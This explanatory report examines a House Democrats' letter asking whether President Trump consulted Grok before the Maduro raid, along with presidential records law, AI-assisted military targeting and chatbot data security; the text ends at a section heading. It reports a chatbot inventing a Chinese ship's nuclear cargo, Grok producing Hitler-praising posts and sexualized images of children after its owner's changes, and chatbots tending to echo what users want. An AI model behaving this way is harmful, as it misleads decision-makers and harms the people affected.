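# The House Democrats' letter asking whether President Trump uses Grok for official decisions

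## What did the letter ask, and who sent it?

On October 28, 2026, two senior Democrats in the US House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Robert Garcia of California, wrote to President Donald Trump to ask whether he takes advice from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, in his official duties. They wrote that if he did, the law required him to keep both the questions and the answers. They also asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11.

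They were responding to a story TIME published on October 1. Cortellessa (2026) recounts in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* that an official who was in the room told the magazine Trump spent hours asking Grok questions during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. One question reportedly concerned Venezuela, and on January 3, 2026, US forces captured that country's president, Nicolás Maduro. The news agency AFP (2026) noted in *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* that no evidence had emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

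### The two authors

Raskin is the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the House Judiciary Committee, and Garcia holds the same position on the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Republicans held the House and chaired both committees when the two men wrote. Raskin, a former professor of constitutional law, deals with the Justice Department and the separation of powers on Judiciary. Garcia, a former mayor of Long Beach, sits on the House's main investigative committee, which also covers federal records. Cortellessa points out that both men stood to become chairmen if Democrats won the midterm elections. They dated their letter six days before the vote, which made it clearly useful in a campaign, and its language is heated.

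Both men had dealt with the subject before. In July 2025, Raskin signed a letter from Friedman, Gottheimer and colleagues (2025) asking the Defense Department to confirm that it had dealt with the root causes of Grok's "extremist outputs". Democrats on the Oversight Committee wrote to the General Services Administration, which buys and runs services for other agencies, after FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that the agency's coders seemed to be testing Grok. In the Senate, Ossoff's office (2026) released a letter asking Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, among other things, whether Musk's social network X or any third party would have access to the department's prompts and outputs.

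Those earlier letters concerned agencies, whose records fall under the Federal Records Act. The October letter concerned the president himself, whose records fall under the Presidential Records Act (PRA). Congress passed the PRA in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, to make the official records of a president and close staff public property. Sneed explains in *Historians suing Trump administration say National Archives won't commit to preserving presidential records* that presidents and their staff must preserve those records. The National Archives takes custody of them when the president leaves office.

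Raskin and Garcia were already defending the PRA in court. In August 2026, *House Democrats Litigation Task Force Submits Amicus Brief Defending Watergate Era Law* announced a brief supporting the law and included statements from both men. In his, Garcia accused Trump of wanting to "shred any and all evidence" of corruption. Both lawmakers therefore already believed that the White House meant to escape the PRA when they learned of the report about Grok, which raised the issue of a new kind of record.

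### Grok and Musk

A chatbot is a program that replies to questions in ordinary language. The user's typed or spoken input is the prompt, and the chatbot's reply is the output. Musk's AI company, xAI, built Grok and owned it when Trump and Musk met in December 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026, and by the time of the letter the AI business was called SpaceXAI. Musk controlled Grok throughout, so the lawmakers' description of it as "Elon Musk's" chatbot is accurate for the dates of both the meeting and the letter.

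Musk advised Trump in the first months of 2025 and led the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office. At the end of May he was leaving to return to his businesses, according to Kimmins (2026), in *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. In June he and Trump quarrelled in public over Trump's budget bill. By December Musk was back in the Oval Office with Grok, and on September 29, 2026, he was photographed beside Trump outside the West Wing after a meeting on artificial intelligence. Raskin and Garcia call him "your former advisor", which is accurate about the job but gives little idea of the access he had kept. Kimmins also notes that the Pentagon signed a multi-million-dollar deal with Musk's company in July 2025 to use Grok.

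### What Raskin and Garcia wrote

In the letter, which they posted online, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) first ask whether Trump has "actually been soliciting advice" from Grok to help him carry out his duties as president. If he has, they write, the prompts and outputs are "the sole property of the United States" and he must preserve them. In a footnote, they cite the Presidential Records Act's clause on ownership and its definition of a presidential record.

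The lawmakers' claim extends well beyond one evening with Musk to cover prompts from the president's staff and from advisers in the Executive Office of the President (EOP), meaning the White House staff and the offices that advise and assist the president. Besides Grok, they name OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity, an AI search tool from the company of the same name. The words "including, but not limited to" leave the list open. The claim covers only prompts that someone submits while carrying out the president's "constitutional, statutory, or other official or ceremonial duties", a phrase the lawmakers took from the Act. It would therefore exclude personal prompts, such as a question about a golf swing.

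Everything the Democrats say about the December session comes from what they call "public reports", namely the TIME story and a summary of it on the technology news site TechCrunch, from which they quote Grok's answer about Maduro. They offer no document or witness of their own. They begin by asking whether Trump consulted Grok, but within a page they treat it as fact, without presenting any new evidence. In the first of their three grounds for concern they tell him "you consulted Grok—but not Congress", and in the second they write "Now we discover that you sought advice" on the Venezuelan operation.

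The first ground combines two complaints, that Trump attacked Venezuela without authorization from Congress, which has the power to declare war, and that he brought into foreign policy a technology that is "highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone". The constitutional complaint does not depend on Grok, because if the president needed a vote in Congress, he needed it whether or not he had discussed the plan with a chatbot. The complaint about error does depend on the chatbot, and the lawmakers support it with two military cases. In one, an intelligence report that relied on a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship that US forces were preparing to intercept. In the other, a US strike on an Iranian elementary school killed at least 123 children, and the letter quotes reporting that blamed the strike partly on "overreliance" on AI. AFP observed that neither case establishes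 a role for Grok.

The letter's second concern is security. Raskin and Garcia write that "unsecured use of AI chatbots" by Trump and his closest advisers exposes the country to acute risks. They cite past carelessness, including Hegseth sending details of impending strikes to his wife, his brother and his personal lawyer over unsecured channels. They also point to prediction markets, where Americans can bet on invasions, and to an American soldier whom prosecutors charged with using classified information to bet on Maduro's fall.

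These examples are about people who leaked or exploited secrets, and none of the leaks passed through a chatbot. They make it easier to believe that someone in this administration might type a secret into Grok, but they don't show that anyone did. The lawmakers also don't say which version of Grok Trump used or on whose device, and whether that use was "unsecured" depends on both.

Under the same heading, they raise Musk's business in China, a close ally of Maduro's government. According to a footnote, Tesla, Musk's car company, took in $4.7 billion in revenue from China between April and June 2026, about 17 percent of its total for the quarter. The lawmakers are concerned that a president who discusses a secret operation with a privately owned chatbot may be exposing it to the owner, who in this case had major business interests at risk in a country that backed the target. They do not allege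 that Musk passed anything to Beijing.

The third ground is influence. The lawmakers warn of "unknown and unaccountable third parties", though their examples concern Musk, who is well known. They cite reports that Musk told Grok's engineers to embrace sexualized material, and an estimate that the chatbot went on to produce 23,000 sexualized images depicting children in 11 days. They also recall July 2025, when Grok produced posts praising Hitler after Musk ordered changes to stop its "politically correct" answers. They want Trump to infer that an owner who can change a chatbot's answers for the public can also change them for a president. They neither have nor claim to have evidence that Musk tampered with Grok in December 2025.

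The letter's most quoted passage comes next, in three sentences that each begin with "if". The Democrats write that Americans have a right to know if the president relies on "a Musk-designed, Hitler-friendly chatbot with a predilection for child pornography", or if the military killed "dozens" of schoolchildren on a chatbot's faulty advice (a page earlier, they put the number at 123 or more). The third sentence raises the possibility that "an unelected oligarch" may be steering policy "through his AI-generated alter ego". The press release about the letter from House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026) quotes that sentence in full.

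Everything in the passage depends on those conditions, so none of it is an outright assertion. Readers who saw the sentence about Grok quoted alone in a news story could easily miss that.

### The request, the dates and the reply

Raskin and Garcia asked Trump to preserve his conversations with Grok and requested a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on November 11, which gave the White House two weeks. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the briefing was to cover record-keeping, contracts with AI companies and cybersecurity. The lawmakers also asked whether Trump had consulted Grok in front of Musk or other people from outside the government, according to *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

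In their press release, House Oversight Committee Democrats describe a call to preserve the records of the conversations and a request for a briefing about them. They don't mention demanding that the White House hand over the conversations, although the headline of that last article says Democrats demanded the "records". Preservation comes first because if someone deletes a chat, no later Congress, court or historian can recover it from the White House, even if the law entitles them to see it.

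Accounts differ on when the letter became public. It is dated Wednesday, October 28. Politico obtained it first, and Kimmins was writing about Politico's copy by 8:31 a.m. Washington time on October 29. The Oversight Democrats issued their press release the same day. Cortellessa, writing on October 30, incorrectly says Raskin and Garcia unveiled the letter that day, one day after the press release.

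The White House first responded through an unnamed official, who told Politico: "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law." Kimmins repeats the quote. AFP also asked for comment but received no immediate response.

The official neither confirmed nor denied that Trump had consulted Grok, the question in the letter's first sentence. The answer on preservation sounds like a yes, but it depends on the meaning of "required", and the official did not say whether the White House counts chatbot prompts among the records it must keep. It is also unclear which law the official had in mind, because the Justice Department had by then produced a memo, which Sneed describes, declaring the PRA unconstitutional. Someone who accepted that memo could give Politico the same answer in good faith and keep none of the chats.

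## What is known about Trump's session with Grok before the Venezuela operation?

Nearly everything the public knows about the session comes from about 130 words in a long TIME profile, *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026). Cortellessa wrote it after touring the White House grounds with the president and interviewing him on September 28. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduced the passage on Grok the evening it appeared, so readers can compare the original with later interpretations.

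According to that passage, Musk returned to the Oval Office in December 2025 for a "clandestine" meeting, and Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and his legacy. At the time, Trump was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats he alleged were smuggling drugs. He asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. Grok reportedly replied that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his fall. Trump ordered the mission the following month. People celebrated in the streets, and Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

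As far as TIME describes them, the hours of questions were about Trump himself. TIME mentions only one question about Venezuela and doesn't report how long the two men spent on it.

### Who told TIME

Cortellessa attributes his account of Grok's answer to "the official present". He cites "officials", who may not have been in the room, for Trump's admiration of the chatbot. He gives the rest without attribution, including the meeting, the hours of questions and the question about Maduro. In TIME's follow-up of October 30, he attributes the hours of questions to an official who was present and calls the meeting "previously undisclosed". The same official is probably the source for the question about Maduro, since whoever heard the answer presumably heard the question, but TIME doesn't say so.

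The account of the session therefore rests on one unnamed official who witnessed it. That is better than hearsay, and TIME's reporter presumably knows who the official is and could judge how much they were able to see. Readers can't judge that, or what the official stood to gain by talking. The conversation was also up to ten months old by the time TIME published the account. After that long, a witness can still remember that a president quizzed a chatbot about capturing a foreign leader, but is much less likely to remember the wording. The wording matters because chatbots tend to go along with what a user seems to want.

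The passage also omits the exact date in December, who typed or spoke the questions, and whether Trump asked anything else about Venezuela. Nobody has published a log or a screenshot of the chat.

### What changed in the retelling

Raskin and Garcia put part of Grok's answer in quotation marks. House Judiciary Committee Democrats attribute the words "deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate his downfall" to the chatbot, but Cortellessa wrote them to summarize what the official remembered. The phrase "and that" indicates reported speech. Grok's exact wording is not public.

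The lawmakers quoted TechCrunch's summary rather than TIME itself, so Grok's answer reached Congress through the official, Cortellessa and a TechCrunch reporter. Cortellessa wrote that the chatbot "responded", but the lawmakers changed this to "advised", which fits their letter's concern about Trump taking advice from Grok.

Other writers went further. TechCrunch wrote in its headline, which the lawmakers reproduce in their footnotes, that Grok "reportedly encouraged" Trump to capture Maduro. Сизов (2026) closely follows the TechCrunch story in Ukrainian, but its headline, *Стало відомо, що Grok підбурював Трампа до захоплення президента Венесуели*, means that Grok "incited" Trump to seize Venezuela's president. The article also attributes the "ingenious" remark to the same single source as the rest, whereas TIME attributed it to "officials". In the Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump,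 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, Tomazin (2026) opens by saying that Trump spent hours asking whether Venezuelans would celebrate. This misreads TIME, though she later correctly describes the hours as being about his presidency and legacy. Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) at least left the matter as a question.

None of these writers reported a new source for the stronger claim. In TIME's account, Grok predicted how people would react to an idea Trump already had. Cortellessa does not report that Grok recommended the raid, though a prediction can encourage someone.

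### What Trump, Musk and the company have said

TIME's article included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the exchange, according to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), an unsigned blog post. The omission is odd, because TIME's reporters spent 75 minutes with Trump three days before the magazine published the article.

The interview transcript that TIME (2026) published opens with a question about Trump's dinner the night before with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Trump answered that regulators could put companies out of business, that America was well ahead of the world and that investors were putting trillions of dollars into the country. Bot Mutiny reports that when asked in the interview about reports that OpenAI's agents had meddled with federal websites, Trump replied, "Who breached it?" It also reports that he described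 a planned group of industry leaders who would advise him on policy. These remarks are about the AI industry and how to govern it, and they neither support nor contradict the story about Grok.

Two weeks earlier, on September 13, Trump was flying home from the Irish Open at his golf course in Ireland when a reporter asked how he used AI. "I don't want to tell you that," he said, according to Raw Story's *Trump's attempt to dodge AI question immediately backfires* (2026). Abravanel (2026), in *Donald Trump Refuses To Reveal What He Uses AI For*, took the exchange as confirmation that he uses AI personally, as did Ferguson (2026), in *Trump Says He's Using AI—but Refuses to Explain Further*. That makes the TIME story a little more believable, but Trump did not name Grok or say that he used AI for official work, and he spoke before the story came out.

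The Daily Beast reported in January that, after the raid, Musk congratulated Trump on the capture and changed his X profile picture to an American flag, while constantly promoting images made with Grok. AFP's October 29 article on the lawmakers' letter, published four weeks after TIME's report, included no comment on the session from Trump, Musk or the company.

### The timeline

The case for Grok's influence depends on the order of events, especially how far the plan had progressed when Trump asked his question. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the main military dates at a news conference on the day of the raid.

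| Date | Event | Who gave the date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2, 2025 | US forces carry out the first of the boat strikes | Trump, the same day |
| October 15, 2025 | Trump confirms that he has authorized covert CIA action in Venezuela | Trump, to reporters |
| Early December 2025 | The force for the raid is ready and waiting for the right conditions | Caine |
| December 2025, day unknown | Trump asks Grok how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture | TIME |
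| December 23, 2025 | Justice Department lawyers complete an opinion on the legality of the operation | The opinion itself |
| January 2, 2026, 10:46 p.m. in Washington | Trump gives the order to go ahead | Caine |
| January 3, 2026 | US forces capture Maduro in Caracas | Trump and Caine |

Caine said that the preparations had taken months. Intelligence officers had studied where Maduro lived and how he moved, and the troops had rehearsed repeatedly. After early December they waited through Christmas and New Year for the right weather and other conditions. The preparations must have begun well before December, so Grok can't have given Trump the idea. Trump's question also suggests this, since he asked how people would react to a capture, not what he should do about Maduro.

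People had been urging Trump to act against Maduro for much longer. On January 6, 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, aides to the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado met Mike Waltz, Trump's incoming national security adviser. Waltz took notes throughout as they told him that Maduro controlled the gang Tren de Aragua, according to The Japan Times (2025). Machado was trying to ally herself with the hawks on Trump's team. The narrator of KQED's *The War Cabinet*, a television documentary covering events from the boat strikes to Maduro's capture and the war with Iran, also emphasizes the influence of people around Trump, describing a president "enabled and empowered by his own war cabinet".

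None of this rules out an influence on the final decision, since Trump could have called off the raid until the evening of January 2. The session took place between two days and a month before he gave the order. If it was in the first days of December, he still had weeks to deliberate, but if it was after Christmas, he already had a trained force in place and a legal opinion, so Grok had less left to influence.

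### Did Grok's answer lead to the raid?

AFP wrote that no evidence had emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, and TIME's report supports this. TIME reported that Trump asked Grok a question, got an answer and, some weeks later, gave the order. No official in the report says that Trump had been undecided, that the answer persuaded him or that he mentioned Grok when he discussed the raid with his commanders.

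The remark about Grok being "ingenious" may link the December session to Trump's decision, depending on when he formed that opinion. People usually "come away" from a meeting, and if Trump left the session that impressed, he had a high opinion of Grok's forecast during the weeks when he made his decision. But Cortellessa puts the remark after the celebrations, and the lawmakers read it that way too. On their reading, Trump admired Grok because events seemed to have proved it right, so the remark isn't evidence of how much he trusted it beforehand. The sentence's placement in TIME favours the lawmakers' reading, though its wording leaves room for the other.

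Grok's reported answer also contained very little new information. Maduro had claimed victory in the July 2024 presidential election without publishing detailed results, while the opposition published tally sheets showing that he had lost by a wide margin. Millions of Venezuelans had left the country. Almost any adviser could have told Trump that many of them would celebrate, and Machado's aides surely would have. If he had heard the same thing from everyone else, Grok's answer is unlikely to have made the difference, unless he trusted Grok more than he trusted the people around him.

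The forecast was also very hard to get wrong. "Many" Venezuelans could be a small share of the population, and the celebrations the lawmakers mention were among exiles in the United States. Fakes spread online within hours, which makes it harder to tell from the internet how widely people celebrated. MCAC's *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (2026), an article on the site of a Maryland state security centre, describes AI-generated images of the capture and misleading videos of Venezuelans celebrating around the world. Trump and Musk were among the public figures who shared such material, and The Daily Beast reported that Musk had fallen for a fake video of celebrations. If Trump judged Grok's forecast by what he saw online, some of the evidence for it may have been AI-generated.

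The reported answer also did not address harder questions, such as who would govern afterwards. According to TIME, Trump says the rise of Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's former vice president, brought Venezuela under Washington's influence. Tomazin points out that Venezuelans had not had a free election by October 2026.

To show that Grok affected the decision, investigators would need the chat, with its date and the exact wording of the questions. They would also need someone who was advising Trump in December to say that he was hesitating before the session and cited Grok's answer afterwards. Notes from a planning meeting would be better evidence than anyone's recollection, because TIME's story has since influenced people's memories of that month. A record showing that Trump had made up his mind before he met Musk would nearly settle that Grok did not affect the decision. Senate Democrats' *President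 Trump Speaks with Reporters from the New York Times* (2026) reproduces a long interview from January 7, four days after the raid, which begins with his decision to capture Maduro. The reporters had no reason to ask about a chatbot, because the meeting with Musk was still secret.

Public information supports, at most, the claim that Grok may have added to Trump's confidence when he was already preparing to act.

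### The dispute over Congress

Raskin and Garcia's separate complaint that Trump bypassed Congress rests on Article I of the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war. Their phrase "you consulted Grok—but not Congress" also recalls the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires presidents to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. Presidents of both parties have read that law narrowly, and Congress has seldom enforced it. In January 2026 the Senate split 50–50 over whether to take up a resolution barring further military action in Venezuela without Congress's approval, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie to block it.

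The administration says the raid was an arrest. Prosecutors in New York had charged Maduro with narco-terrorism in 2020, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on the day of the raid that the military had gone in to help the Justice Department seize an indicted fugitive. Rubio and Trump also defended not telling Congress beforehand, saying a leak could have endangered the mission. The December 23 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions guide the executive branch, concluded that Trump did not need a vote in Congress because the operation, as planned, would be too limited to count as a war in the constitutional sense. Earlier administrations used similar reasoning for the bombing of Libya in 2011 and of Syria in 2018, but these precedents come from the executive's own lawyers, not the courts. The argument is harder to reconcile with the scale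 of the raid, which involved more than 150 aircraft by Caine's count, or with what Trump said afterwards. The New York Times reporters began their interview by reminding him that he had declared the United States in charge of Venezuela for the foreseeable future, which goes well beyond making an arrest.

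## Did AI errors cause the two military incidents the letter cites?

Besides accusing Trump of bypassing Congress, Raskin and Garcia accused him of bringing an error-prone technology into foreign policy, citing two incidents from the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on February 28, 2026. Reporting supports the charge in the case of a Chinese ship, which US forces nearly boarded because of a chatbot's mistake. It supports the charge less strongly in the case of an Iranian school hit by a missile. The military was using AI to select targets at the time, but the best-documented cause is an uncorrected database error.

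### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They report that an intelligence report circulated across the US military in the spring, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Their sources were four people familiar with the episode.

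The claim came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees US special forces. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays the account of CNN's sources. The analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then had AI write up that answer in the military's usual format for intelligence.

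The report's formatting may have done as much harm as the wrong answer, because it looked like any other report and gave commanders no obvious reason to suspect that its main claim came from a chatbot. They began preparing to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation. The ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive identifies the officials or explains what made them look again, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

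One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". The lawmakers similarly write that an interception "could have easily precipitated a war with China". Nobody can test these claims because the boarding never happened. The Maritime Executive's view is easier to defend. It expected a boarding to cause a serious diplomatic incident and thought a wider conflict was possible in the wrong circumstances.

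The chatbot's answer set off the operation only because the analyst failed to check it and commanders acted on it before anyone had examined the evidence. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be reliable and traceable, and personnel to use appropriate judgment. But CNN found that different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. In January, Hegseth had announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, which included speeding up the use of intelligence. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

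CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before. That is good support for the lawmakers' statement that the ship incident was not an "isolated or aberrational mistake", and better support than the school incident they used as their example.

No public account identifies the chatbot. CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. If it was an ordinary commercial chatbot, the analyst may have exposed classified intelligence as well as getting the cargo wrong. If it was a government system, the mistake came from a tool the military had presumably approved for such work.

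### The school in Minab

The missile strike took place on February 28, the first day of the war. It hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The Associated Press article *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

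Counts of the dead differ, but the figures for children agree closely. On March 11, Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the total at 175 or more. RT's *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026) gives more than 120 pupils aged 6 to 13 and 26 teachers, or about 150 in total. The lawmakers cite at least 123 children, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimated 120. Turse's larger total may include other adults, or it may have been too high, since Turse wrote less than two weeks after the strike.

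Turse reported that the Pentagon had found that US forces fired the missile, and attributed the deaths to a "targeting error". Trump still doubted this in June, saying that "maybe it wasn't our missile" and that he had seen nothing to make him believe it was. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the strike a "calculated, phased assault" and a war crime.

Investigators reportedly found something closer to negligence than to either man's version. RT, a Russian state outlet, was summarizing a June Bloomberg article that cited people familiar with an inquiry by US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East. US records listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that it was an elementary school and recorded the change, but in a digital tool that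 wasn't connected to the official database the Pentagon uses to prepare strikes. The analyst's superiors missed the update, and it never reached the commanders. At least one other tool, which analysts used for notes on imagery, wasn't connected to the database either.

RT has an interest in publicizing American failures, but The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, also describes a missed note and systems that did not communicate. This explanation also fits earlier reporting by CNN. According to Military Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings had told CNN that Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence agency. The correction was more than six years old by then.

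Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had ordered the inquiry. His investigators finished in April, but the command had not published their findings by late June. Journalists have supplied most of the detail since. Their work includes a long report from Drop Site News, which its reporter Jeremy Scahill discussed on NPR in October (Bartlam, Aslam and colleagues, 2026, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*).

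### What "overreliance" could mean

The House Judiciary Committee Democrats took the word from Bloomberg's investigation of September 18, *Inside the US 'Kill Chain' That Destroyed an Iranian School*, by Ben Bartenstein and Krishna Karra. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. In their letter, the Democrats quote only the phrase containing the word and don't explain who relied on AI or for what.

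The main AI-assisted system in the campaign was the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to find and manage targets. Journalist Katrina Manson described it in an NPR interview reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. Operators see a digital map, similar to Google Earth, fed by more than 160 streams of intelligence. Computer vision software, which recognizes objects in images, helps analyze the intelligence. Maven also drew on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that Trump started the war with the help of Anthropic's tools within hours of declaring that the government would stop using them.

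These systems let the military work very fast. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and enabled US forces to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is more than one target every minute and a half. Planners had probably prepared many of them before the war, but the pace still left little time to recheck a building.

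Whether AI contributed to the deaths in Minab depends largely on whether a human verified the target, a question Military Times describes as central to the inquiries. The magazine found no official answer. If officers skipped the check because software had presented the coordinates as ready to use, "overreliance" is a fair description. If someone did check, but against the same outdated database, the school would still have appeared as a naval facility and the AI would have made little difference.

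The military has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers picked the wrong building. Databases that should have caught the error did not have the embassy's new address. AI might even have prevented the Minab strike if it had been connected to the tool containing the 2019 note. The Decoder points out that the military is looking to AI to close such gaps.

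None of these accounts describes a chatbot recommending that US forces hit the school, a possibility Raskin and Garcia raise as a hypothetical. It is reasonable to ask, because a language model was part of the targeting system. But the reported failure began with people and databases, years before the military used Claude or Grok.

### Grok's part in the Iran war

AFP correctly observes that neither case establishes a role for Grok, but the government has said under oath that the military used Grok in the same war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, made the statement in a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, brought against xAI over gas turbines that power its data center near Memphis. The Justice Department submitted it as evidence on June 15 with a brief defending the turbines on national security grounds.

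Stanley wrote that Grok was already in use within Project Maven, the program behind the Maven Smart System, according to *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story on Space War. The program initially ran on Claude. Stanley also wrote that US forces were able to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign.

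Reporters disagreed about what Stanley was crediting for this. AFP took him to mean Maven, while Fields (2026), in *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran*, wrote in The Hill that he meant the chatbot. The longer quotation in her article fits AFP's reading better but gives Grok some of the credit, because Stanley then presented the strikes as proof of how much more efficient the "Grok Gov Model", the government version of Grok, had made operations. Neither reading means that Grok fired anything, although the headlines could suggest it did.

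Stanley's 96 hours may have been the first four days of the war, which would fit the 1,000 targets hit on the first day. If so, his sentence implies that Grok was helping the military when the missile struck the school in Minab. But the Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Anthropic's tools in the opening attack, and Stanley's statement that Grok was "already" part of Maven describes June, not February. There is therefore better evidence that the military used Claude that day than that it used Grok, and no public evidence connects either model to the choice of the school.

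Stanley also had a reason to emphasize Grok's importance, since he was helping to keep its data center running. He was under oath, so he probably didn't invent its military use. But "greatly increased operational efficiency" is praise, and the quoted passages include no figures showing how much of the increase came from Grok.

The work Stanley described went beyond targeting. Fields quotes a list that includes military planning, writing and summarizing reports, logistics, personnel management and medical supply lines. Stanley also counted Grok among three products fit for "mission-critical operations" at the top secret level, according to Dunya News' *Pentagon used Elon Musk's Grok AI to fire missiles at Iran* (2026). The analyst in the ship case had used a chatbot on classified material and then used AI to write the report. Grok could have done that job, but so could its competitors, and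 a list of capabilities from June is not evidence of which product the analyst used in the spring.

Raskin and Garcia don't mention Stanley's statement when they discuss the two incidents. It links Musk's chatbot to military operations more firmly than either of their examples does, though it concerns the Pentagon's version of Grok, not whatever Trump and Musk used in the Oval Office in December 2025.

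### A president in the analyst's place

The ship incident more closely resembles what TIME reported about Trump. The analyst asked a chatbot a national security question, believed the answer and passed it on. If a trained intelligence analyst can do this, a president can too. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, on people using language models. They spent less and less time checking the results, and they relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this reliance "cognitive surrender".

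But the analyst asked a factual question about what a ship was carrying. Trump asked for a forecast of public feeling, and the reported answer was a vague and widely shared view, so the ship incident gives no reason to think that Grok misled him. Trump also knew that he was hearing from a chatbot, whereas the commanders had a document that concealed a chatbot's involvement. His position was riskier in one respect, though. Other people see an analyst's report before anyone boards a ship, and officials had the time and authority to stop the operation. Advisers can question a president's judgment, but they can't overrule him or correct a chatbot's answer that they never hear about.

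The school strike is less relevant to presidential advice. It shows the danger of acting quickly on old information, which applies to chatbots as much as to targeting databases. But nobody has reported that anyone asked a chatbot about the school and got a bad answer.

The ship incident also supports the lawmakers' request to preserve the chats. Officials stopped the boarding because they could trace the main claim in a finished report to a chatbot. Investigators may be unable to do the same for a president's decision if nobody kept the chat.

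## What did the lawmakers want to know about AI vendors and data security?

Raskin and Garcia also wanted to know who else could read the president's chats. They asked for a White House representative to explain privately which AI companies the White House deals with, on what terms, and what keeps secrets out of the chatbots. Wilkinson reports that they chose November 11 to give their committees time for legislation and other remedies.

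A post on X that Tech Times UK reproduces counts ten demands. Wilkinson, Tech Times UK and AFP between them describe eight subjects.

| Subject of the briefing | What an answer would show |
|---|---|
| Retention of prompts and outputs | Whether anyone in the White House saves chats, and who decides which ones |
| Contracts with AI companies | Whether the White House negotiated its own terms or its staff accept the public ones |
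| Training on government inputs | Whether text from the White House can go into a model that the public uses |
| Detection of non-compliance | Whether anyone would notice an aide pasting a memo into an unapproved chatbot |
| Cybersecurity safeguards | How well accounts and devices would withstand a thief or a foreign intelligence service |
| Limits on classified information | Which subjects staff must keep out of a chatbot altogether |
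| Access by third parties | Whether a vendor's employees, subcontractors or owner can read the chats |
| Past incidents | Whether any of this has already gone wrong |

Some of these answers would be of little use without the others. A retention policy only helps with chats that the White House can access. If an aide uses a private account, the vendor may have the only full copy, which it keeps for a period that depends on its terms. Nobody has reported whose phone or account Trump used in December 2025. If it was Musk's, the White House may never have had a copy to preserve.

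The same gap makes misuse harder to detect. Employers usually look for it with software on office networks and work phones. This software can block a chatbot's website, record who visits it or flag text from a marked document, but it can't monitor what happens on a visitor's phone. An IT department that can discipline an aide also has much less power when the user is the president.

Limits on classified information also apply differently to the president. Staff who type classified information into a public chatbot break the rules for handling it and may commit a crime. A president's authority over classification comes from the office itself, and presidents can generally share secrets with whomever they choose. If Trump did reveal a military plan to Grok, he may have been reckless without breaking any classification rule. The lawmakers' question therefore matters more for the many people who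 work for him.

### From a phone to the company's servers

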